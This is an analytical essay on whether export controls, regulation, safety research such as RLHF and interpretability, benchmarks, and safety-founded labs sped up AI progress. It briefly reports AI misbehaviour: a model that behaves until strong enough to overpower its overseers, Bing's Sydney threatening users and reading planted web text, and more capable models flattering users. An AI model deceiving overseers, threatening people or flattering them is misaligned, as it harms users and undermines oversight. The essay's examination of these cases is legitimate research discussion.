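Export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether policy can change the speed of AI. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have been limited in which chips they can buy, while American companies have bought as many as they could get. If chips matter as much as they do in most models of AI progress, the Chinese companies should have fallen behind.

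Chinese models are behind American ones, but not by much. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council thinks the gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to build their next models. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the difference in performance "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure for that difference as 2.7%.

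A small difference in scores is consistent with a lag of seven months. When the leaders improve quickly, they reach today's scores only a few months before their rivals, and many tests hardly separate models near the top of the scale. The lag also depends on how one measures it. Companies release models weeks or months apart and their scores rarely match exactly, so scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

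The measured lag between Chinese and American models can depend heavily on which dates are compared. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147, close enough for their margins of error to overlap. Moonshot released its model almost seven months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but more than ten months after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

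None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would have been without them. Those companies also have less money, and Brookings, a US think tank, attributes their shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. The restrictions have also had gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American rules of the time. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a complete ban would do.

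Chinese companies can also copy American models, and US officials have threatened sanctions against companies that illicitly train on those models' outputs. MIRI's estimate that the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls about 16-fold a year is a rough guide to how much a company gains by following. At that rate, a company can match a seven-month-old model with a fifth of the original compute, so controls could take away four-fifths of its chips and leave it only seven months behind. The compute gap between individual models can be even larger. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it came out only four months earlier and scored only two points higher. Both compute figures are rough, but they suggest that compute alone is a poor guide to how far behind a follower will be.

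Supporters of the controls look at chips more than at test scores. CFR calculated that even on very generous assumptions, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Hudson Institute, another think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and expects them to be as much as 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Chinese AI company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in 2026 because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. *US-Chinese AI model* also cites Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks the controls have slowed China's expansion without stopping its development. A lack of compute for customers is a different problem from a lack of compute for research, though the same chips can often do either.

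Critics reply that a shortage of chips led Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) accepts that the controls raised costs, but says developers responded by building models that need less compute. The Cipher Brief likewise credits DeepSeek with getting competitive results from weaker chips by making better use of the memory links between them. If the controls caused those improvements, they may also have sped up frontier AI development, since DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could use them. But every AI company saves money by using less compute, so some of this work would have happened without a shortage.

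The controls are the strongest measure America has taken against anyone's AI. After four years, they can't have set Chinese companies back by more than the whole gap, which has averaged seven months, unless those companies would otherwise have taken the lead. Nor have they clearly slowed the companies' yearly progress, since a company that stays seven months behind is improving as fast as the leader. The same cut in chips might have slowed a company at the frontier much more, because it would have had nobody to copy.

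### The case that rules slow useful work

Accelerationists worry about lost benefits as well as lost research. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Investors who agree with Andreessen also argue that a start-up with ten employees can't afford the lawyers that Google can.

In a 2022 study of Google's app store, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had driven out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. In 2024, Meta withheld some AI models from the EU and Apple delayed its AI features there, and both blamed European rules. These cases support the claim that regulation can keep useful products from people. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI development, because neither Meta nor Apple stopped developing the technology, and an app maker with no legal staff is very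 different from OpenAI.

According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warned that tighter safety rules could help China. If the American lead is about seven months, a disclosure rule that takes each company a day a year won't threaten it. A rule that stopped American training runs for half a year might, unless Chinese companies depend so much on copying that they would soon slow down too.

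Sacks objects instead to what he calls regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in 2026 he called Amodei's plan for federal legislation regulatory capture too. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that others outside Anthropic also responded coldly to the plan, which would let the government block risky training runs.

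The charge is plausible for the plan's more demanding parts. Parekh describes the power to block training as close to a licence to train, and an established company can get a licence more easily than a newcomer. The charge is less plausible for the state laws. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most of the two bills' requirements would apply to Anthropic but not to a ten-person start-up.

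Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia profits from looser export rules, and the investors behind Leading the Future own shares in AI companies. Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, he would still have to show that its proposals slow AI down. Rules that shut out newcomers could slow progress by reducing competition, or they could have little effect if the newcomers were too far behind to compete.

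## Whether safety research has made AI more capable

Most safety researchers want more time before powerful AI arrives, but some of their work may make it arrive sooner. A method that makes a model better behaved can also make it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model. Research into how models work can show engineers how to design better ones. A new test can also speed up progress, because developers find it easier to improve what they can measure.

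### How RLHF works and why safety researchers built it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

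With a language model, people usually start by writing good answers for the model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then compare pairs of the model's own answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

P(people prefer *a* to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where σ is the same kind of S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

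*r* − *β* × drift.

Drift measures how far the model has moved from the version that imitated people, and *β* sets the penalty for it. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

Christiano had argued since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it on their judgements. He expected basic versions to fail on powerful systems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model might behave until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But those remedies also required a model to learn from slow, expensive human feedback. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered that impractical, and he built RLHF partly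 to show them that it was practical.

The work took longer than Christiano had planned. A 2017 attempt with language models looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, then started a larger team. It finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, then left OpenAI in early 2021. Another team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, turned the method into a product called InstructGPT.

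InstructGPT showed the commercial value of RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. But RLHF added little knowledge. Scores on some standard language tests fell, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary pretraining text back in to limit the drop. The model became much more useful but not much smarter, so whether RLHF increased its capability depends partly on whether "capability" means usefulness or intelligence.

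### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a GPT-3.5 model, stronger than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained for conversation with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

ChatGPT clearly made Google and Microsoft hurry. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" in December, and in January Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. In early February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and a day later Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Both companies were already interested in the technology before ChatGPT came out. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA, and Microsoft had been discussing investing more in OpenAI.

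### The dispute of 2023

In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He later added a guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which would bring powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

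Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had caused the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and raised his estimate by half when he saw the UBS figure. He attributed most of that investment to RLHF because he considered it almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that no other capabilities-focused company had set up RLHF in the two and a half years between the two releases, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

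The two nearly agreed on the money once they compared it with total AI investment, but they continued to disagree about how much time it had gained and how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

Christiano gave most of the credit to other things: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, put it where anyone could try it, and released it when the public had not noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 at the latest, so on his account ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by about three and a half months. He granted that one could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision", but objected to treating all the money that followed as its effect.

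Christiano also thought that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF. Habryka doubted this. He argued that writing enough good examples would have been much harder and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said, when offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were weak. He bet that OpenAI had used example conversations for ChatGPT too. He was right, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, but OpenAI had then added RLHF, presumably because the examples alone weren't good enough. Christiano conceded that supervised fine-tuning works less well.

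The closest thing to a test compared two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One reader who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the models. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so comparing the two shows what reinforcement learning adds but gives little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had collected ratings.

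In February 2023, Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users, and Habryka based a new argument on its behavior. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the next-best method had produced something no company could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply done a poor job, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, neither of which used reinforcement learning, did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. Microsoft kept the product and limited the length of conversations, which suggests that Habryka's conclusion was too strong even if Gwern guessed correctly.

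### What later evidence adds

In May 2023 researchers at Meta fine-tuned a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. That supports Christiano's claim that an impressive chatbot was possible without reinforcement learning. But the researchers warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and Habryka had been talking about robustness. Two months later, Meta's Llama 2 team reported that reinforcement learning had been highly effective for the money and time it took. A company could probably have launched something like ChatGPT without RLHF, but would soon have had good commercial reasons to adopt it.

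How soon RLHF would have been developed without Christiano depends on who else was working on it. Christiano said that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something as good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of it. Habryka wanted an example from a company without ties to Christiano's group. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT was released. That makes a long delay unlikely, but Irving was a senior author on Sparrow, so it isn't the independent example Habryka wanted.

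Conjecture's staff, in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, add that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT, and they faced little market pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to Christiano could therefore have gone unused for some time. This objection is fair for 2017 to 2022 but much weaker for anything discovered since, because companies now compete hard for small improvements.

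Both sides in 2023 left out RLHF's possible effect on reasoning models, which may turn out to be its largest. These models, which appeared in 2024, also depend on reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. RLHF had already given companies the software and experience to run reinforcement learning on large language models. If this brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, Christiano's estimate of a few days would be much too low. But reinforcement learning was a large field long before RLHF, and OpenAI had developed RLHF's main algorithm for games and simulated robots. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from automatically checked answers, with no human ratings. Nobody seems to have estimated how much later reasoning models would have arrived without RLHF.

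The benefits to safety also came later than Christiano had hoped, because debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to start working. He called this the most convincing argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He still thought the work was worthwhile, since it is hard to study difficult alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solutions.

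### Induction heads and new architectures

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small parts of a language model that continue patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head uses the earlier "A B" to raise the probability that "B" comes next. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

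Induction heads rely on attention, the part of a transformer that compares each word with all the words before it. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were worse at language than transformers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why by testing small models on two tasks related to the Anthropic work. In one, the model had to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker. In the other, it had to memorise pairs of symbols and produce the partner of a given one.

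On the first exercise, two existing kinds of state space model scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would score 5%. A model with attention scored 100%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular words and at comparing words in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component keeps track of the most recent words, and another stores information for the rest of the text. The layer compares words by multiplying the components' outputs by the current input. H3 scored 100% on the first exercise and 99.8% on the second.

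H3 also predicted real text better than the older state space models did. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. When Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back into H3, its perplexity fell to 19.6, below the transformer's. But the better of the older models reached 19.8 with the same change, so most of the hybrid's lead over the transformer came from combining attention with a state space model, which doesn't depend on induction heads.

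The designers of Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also thanked researchers who study how transformers work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, counts better state space models among interpretability's successes. It also cites a 2013 case in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining image classifiers to build one that outperformed the rest. People who fear interpretability is dangerous rely on some of the same evidence as people who defend it as useful.

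H3's importance is harder to establish. One reply in *Interpretability externalities case study*, a discussion from 2023, said that no capability gain credited to interpretability had reached the best models or held up at larger scale. That judgement now looks only partly right. Dao later co-designed Mamba, which adapts H3's basic block, and companies including Nvidia have since released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Those models weren't at the frontier, and their main advantage is handling long texts with less computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't rule out that those models use something similar.

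Even then, the discovery of induction heads would deserve only part of the credit. State space models were already improving, and the exercise with pairs of symbols was an established test that could have exposed the same weakness. The discovery may have saved Fu and colleagues some time, but someone would have tried their approach without it.

Another participant in the discussion thought interpretability research was harmful on balance, because any discovery can be used for either safety or capabilities and far more people work on capabilities. He recommended that researchers study models' values directly instead of trying to understand everything. Others replied that broad research can uncover problems nobody knew to look for, and that if interpretability has so far been too weak to help safety much, it has probably been too weak to help capabilities much either.

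### What safety tests measure

Developers train towards the tests that people pay attention to. If a safety test mostly measures general ability, rewarding companies for high scores will reward them for building more capable models. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

To measure the overlap between capability and safety tests, the researchers gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, which was its position along the direction in which the models' capability test scores varied most. This score captured 70.8% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on general capability with their ranking on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer.

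| What the test rewards | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answering expert science questions, for research on supervising AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Avoiding some social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back to them | −66.8% |
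| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the tests they examined track general capability closely. More capable models were better at identifying ethical behaviour, but they were also more likely to flatter users and knew more about weapons. Progress on the flattery and weapons tests is therefore unlikely to come from just building a bigger model.

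These correlations don't show that safety research made AI more capable. The danger is that grants and research teams meant for safety end up funding or doing ordinary capabilities work.

A safety test's formula can affect its correlation with capability as much as its subject does. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with capability, while the other, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with capability.

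*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in R-Judge, a test that asks models to decide whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The test's main score correlated at 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

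Their results also show how unreliable such correlations can be. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but only 0.16 across all 20. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so repeating their analysis with newer ones could change some of their correlations considerably, especially the moderate ones.

Scores on newer tests of what models tend to do correlate less with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how likely models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured ability by users' ratings of models in Chatbot Arena, a public contest between chatbots. Ren and colleagues had treated ratings from the same contest as a test of alignment, so a company whose model rises in those ratings can claim progress on both ability and alignment.

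### FrontierMath

A test meant only to measure capability can also help developers. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished math problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models could solve fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

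Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and some said they might not have taken part if they had. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing that role until about the time of the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, who later left Epoch for Mechanize, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake and said it should have bargained harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check that it hadn't.

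Critics complained that OpenAI might have had an unfair advantage on the score it announced, and that people worried about AI risk had unknowingly helped a frontier company. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version and more compute, so the difference between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

The second complaint bears more directly on acceleration. A company can benefit from a set of problems without training on it, by using the problems to compare training methods. Hard problems with answers that a computer can check were particularly useful as reinforcement learning spread. But OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to write problems without Epoch. FrontierMath probably saved it the time of organising that in one subject, and any company allowed to test its models on the problems would have got some of the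 same benefit. The benchmark probably sped up AI development less than the secrecy damaged trust in Epoch.

### Whether to publish

Some safety researchers think they should keep almost all their results private. They argue that research that helps only alignment is rare, and that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so publishing mostly helps the larger group. They recommend asking whether a result helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and sharing it only with trusted colleagues if it doesn't. Conjecture's staff add that one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's consent. If nine of ten groups keep the same risky result secret, the tenth can still publish it.

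Opponents of secrecy reply that capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can test, and ignore most suggestions that lack strong experimental evidence. A safety researcher who hasn't run those experiments is unlikely to help them much. On this view, safety researchers should think hard before publishing a cheaper way to train models, but needn't worry about sharing an untested idea about training.

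One opponent of secrecy made a numerical argument. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would be at most about 10% faster. If secrecy would slow safety research by 50%, it looks like a bad trade unless safety researchers are unusually good at advancing capabilities by accident.

That comparison, however, treats a month of each kind of progress as equally important. Suppose a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, and secrecy stops all the capability advances that safety researchers would make by accident. If those advances are half as large as the ones they could make on purpose, secrecy does as much good as harm. If they are only a tenth as large, secrecy does five times as much harm as good. All these figures are assumptions,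 and a loss smaller than 50% would make secrecy look better.

Secrecy has some drawbacks. Other researchers can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen, and they may unknowingly repeat it. Students can't learn from it, and universities are less likely to take up the subject. Companies can't adopt safety methods they haven't heard of. Anthropic's redactions likewise made METR's report harder to check. Some researchers also say that fear of revealing something dangerous discourages people from thinking about capabilities at all, even though they need to understand how AI might develop to make it safe.

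Most proposals fall between full secrecy and full openness. A group can share results internally first, then with trusted outsiders, and publish them once it has considered how others might use them. One contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* would hold back a result given strong reason to expect it to advance capabilities, but sees no reason for special caution about interpretability in general. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on interpretability, has said that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review.

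Reviewing each result separately makes sense, given how different RLHF, H3 and FrontierMath turned out to be. But a company has commercial reasons to keep useful discoveries from its rivals, and it can cite safety whether it publishes or withholds a result. Outsiders could judge such reviews better if companies reported how many results they withheld and let an independent researcher examine a sample.

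## Whether companies founded for safety have sped up the race

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and all three now compete to build it. Their defenders think others would build it without them, so careful people should be among the leaders. Their critics think the companies created much of the competition they now say they can't escape.

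### The case for building at the frontier

In 2023, Anthropic gave three reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case researchers couldn't study them in small models. Some safety methods work only with a capable model. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models are dangerous, only experiments on them will provide convincing evidence.

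Anthropic admitted that building frontier models for safety research involves "a difficult trade-off", because it may make dangerous technology arrive sooner. Its plan depended on how hard alignment turns out to be. If the problem is solvable but difficult, Anthropic would find safe training methods and spread them. If it is close to unsolvable, Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn people so that the world could stop developing dangerous AI. It said it would act as if the problem might be unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise.

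This is a good argument for having a frontier model to study, but a weaker one for having the best model or for selling it, unless sales are the only way to pay for the next model.

### OpenAI and the scaling of GPT

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

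Dario Amodei, who oversaw much of OpenAI's safety research, wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with the people giving it feedback. His colleague Alec Radford had just built the first GPT, so the two trained larger versions together, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in February 2019. Amodei then argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, because a long lead would give it time to make the models safe.

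The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that an improved GPT-2 helped win over Bill Gates, the one holdout against a Microsoft investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips then available, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, though Hao reports that some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

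In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published their scaling laws. Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the paper. Its best-known result is

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word and *C* is training compute, provided the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That sounds modest, but the pattern held over a more than millionfold range, so a company could roughly predict how well a huge model would do before paying for it. GPT-3 followed in May, with 175 billion parameters.

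### How early GPT-3 was

Researchers at Baidu reported similar curves in 2017, so the scaling laws alone probably didn't put OpenAI years ahead. GPT-3 was much harder to ignore because it was about ten times larger than any earlier model of its type.

One can estimate GPT-3's lead from the trend in model size. The largest conventional language model announced by February 2019, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. A year later the largest was a Microsoft model with 17 billion. If that growth had continued, someone would have reached GPT-3's size of 175 billion in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3. Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and the start-up AI21 Labs announced one with 178 billion that August.

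The nine-month estimate could easily be too low, because GPT-2 had itself encouraged the trend, each step cost more than the last, and Huawei and AI21 Labs already knew that GPT-3 worked. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research division, urged Google to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. She concludes that no other company would have spent so freely on scaling at the time.

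DeepMind isn't an independent comparison either. Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI's safety group in 2019 and brought a memo on the benefits of scaling language models. DeepMind then put more resources into them in response to GPT-3. Safety researchers therefore helped start the scaling effort at both companies.

GPT-3 may be the best example of safety-minded people greatly speeding up AI. But much of a nine-month lead in 2020 has probably disappeared by now, except to the extent that GPT-3 led companies to invest in chips and data centres sooner.

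### Ellen's charge and the replies

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme for AI safety researchers, argued that the people who later founded Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they repeatedly chose to speed AI up and gave poor safety reasons for doing so. He called his essay "not a balanced analysis", because he thought Anthropic's staff already made their case well. He also admitted that it overstates the safety community's role. Ilya Sutskever officially directed OpenAI's work on scaling, and Alec Radford didn't share the group's commitment to safety.

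Ellen disputes the claim that AI progress was inevitable, citing Google's hesitation. He guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles. He thinks the plan to scale first and make the models safe before release was naive, because it relied on OpenAI's leaders to hold the models back. The leaders began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it, which Amodei had not wanted.

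Amodei and his allies then left to start a competitor. According to Hao, they felt they had to move quickly because their own scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would keep getting more expensive. In Ellen's account, the founders had helped start an expensive race and then hurried to enter it before they were priced out.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was an unreliable source on the company. The employee disputed the claim that Anthropic had published no important safety research, and thought commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. But the employee didn't have time to say which claims were wrong, so readers can't check much of this reply.

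A more detailed reply came from someone who wants people worried about AI to work at frontier companies. He conceded that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct safety benefit, and that Anthropic's leaders had made advanced AI arrive significantly sooner. But he thought a world without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would be worse, because nobody leading the field would care about the risks. He also welcomed the early arrival of language models, because researchers would have longer to study weak ones before strong ones appeared.

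He and Ellen eventually agreed on where they differed. Ellen doesn't believe anyone can keep a fully autonomous AI under control in the long run, and so sees almost no benefit to offset the lost time. Someone who thinks practical safety work on frontier models can succeed could accept Ellen's account of the history and still reject his conclusion.

Another reader disliked the word "accelerationist", which suggests people who want speed for its own sake. The word fits Amodei's position on language models in 2019, when he wanted to scale as fast as possible, but fits poorly in 2026, when he is asking governments to slow the whole industry down.

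### Tallinn's money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety research, was one of the main investors in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Answering Ellen in person, he disagreed with the people who often tell him that AI would have come much more slowly without his investments. He thinks ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He believes Anthropic's founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

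Tallinn nevertheless called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. One investor who stays out changes nothing if another takes his place, but the result may differ if every investor with the same worries stays out. He also conceded that investing had signalled approval, which made him hesitate at the time, and that the names of safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit.

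Wei Dai, a researcher who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, said he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. He doubts that functional decision theory changes much here, since he suspects very few people reason alike enough for one person's choice to count as a choice for the others.

Tallinn is probably right about the money. Amazon alone later invested $8 billion, far more than the first round raised. His concession about recruiting may matter more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and some of them might have refused to join a company owned by ordinary venture capitalists.

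### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic was open from the start about its plan to build more capable models. In its 2021 founding announcement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, the company promised research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and said it would deploy them.

Several people nevertheless came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, understood this as a commitment. Nishad Singh, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX, which also bought shares, reportedly did too. The writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed policy, under which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard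 first. According to a comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an employee described the aim as staying near the front of the pack but "not at the actual front".

Anthropic held back at first, keeping its first Claude for research. If it had launched a chatbot in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the rush of 2023 might have begun up to half a year sooner. That is a real delay, but it ended when a competitor released a similar product.

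But in a leaked April 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic said it wanted to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern thought the pitch could be consistent with what he had heard, because a company can be far ahead in private while selling weaker models. Others doubted that investors would pay billions for a company that planned to sell inferior products.

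In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its rivals on most common tests. When people complained, one employee described the company's strategy as advancing capabilities carefully for the sake of safety research, and said he had never understood it as a promise to stay behind. He added that by then the company relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which let it go as fast as its safeguards allowed.

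Nobody has produced a written promise from Anthropic not to advance the frontier. In 2023 the company wrote only that it didn't wish to advance the rate of AI progress and would be "thoughtful" about demonstrations. But if Moskovitz, Gwern and Singh all misunderstood Amodei in the same way, he was at least unclear about something that mattered a great deal to them. Anthropic probably gained goodwill and staff from the misunderstanding.

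Claude 3 did little to speed up AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, and Claude 3 clearly beat it on only one major test, a set of expert science questions. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude 3 on some other major tests. The release mattered more as a sign of what Anthropic would do later. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the world's models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

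### The end of the promise to pause

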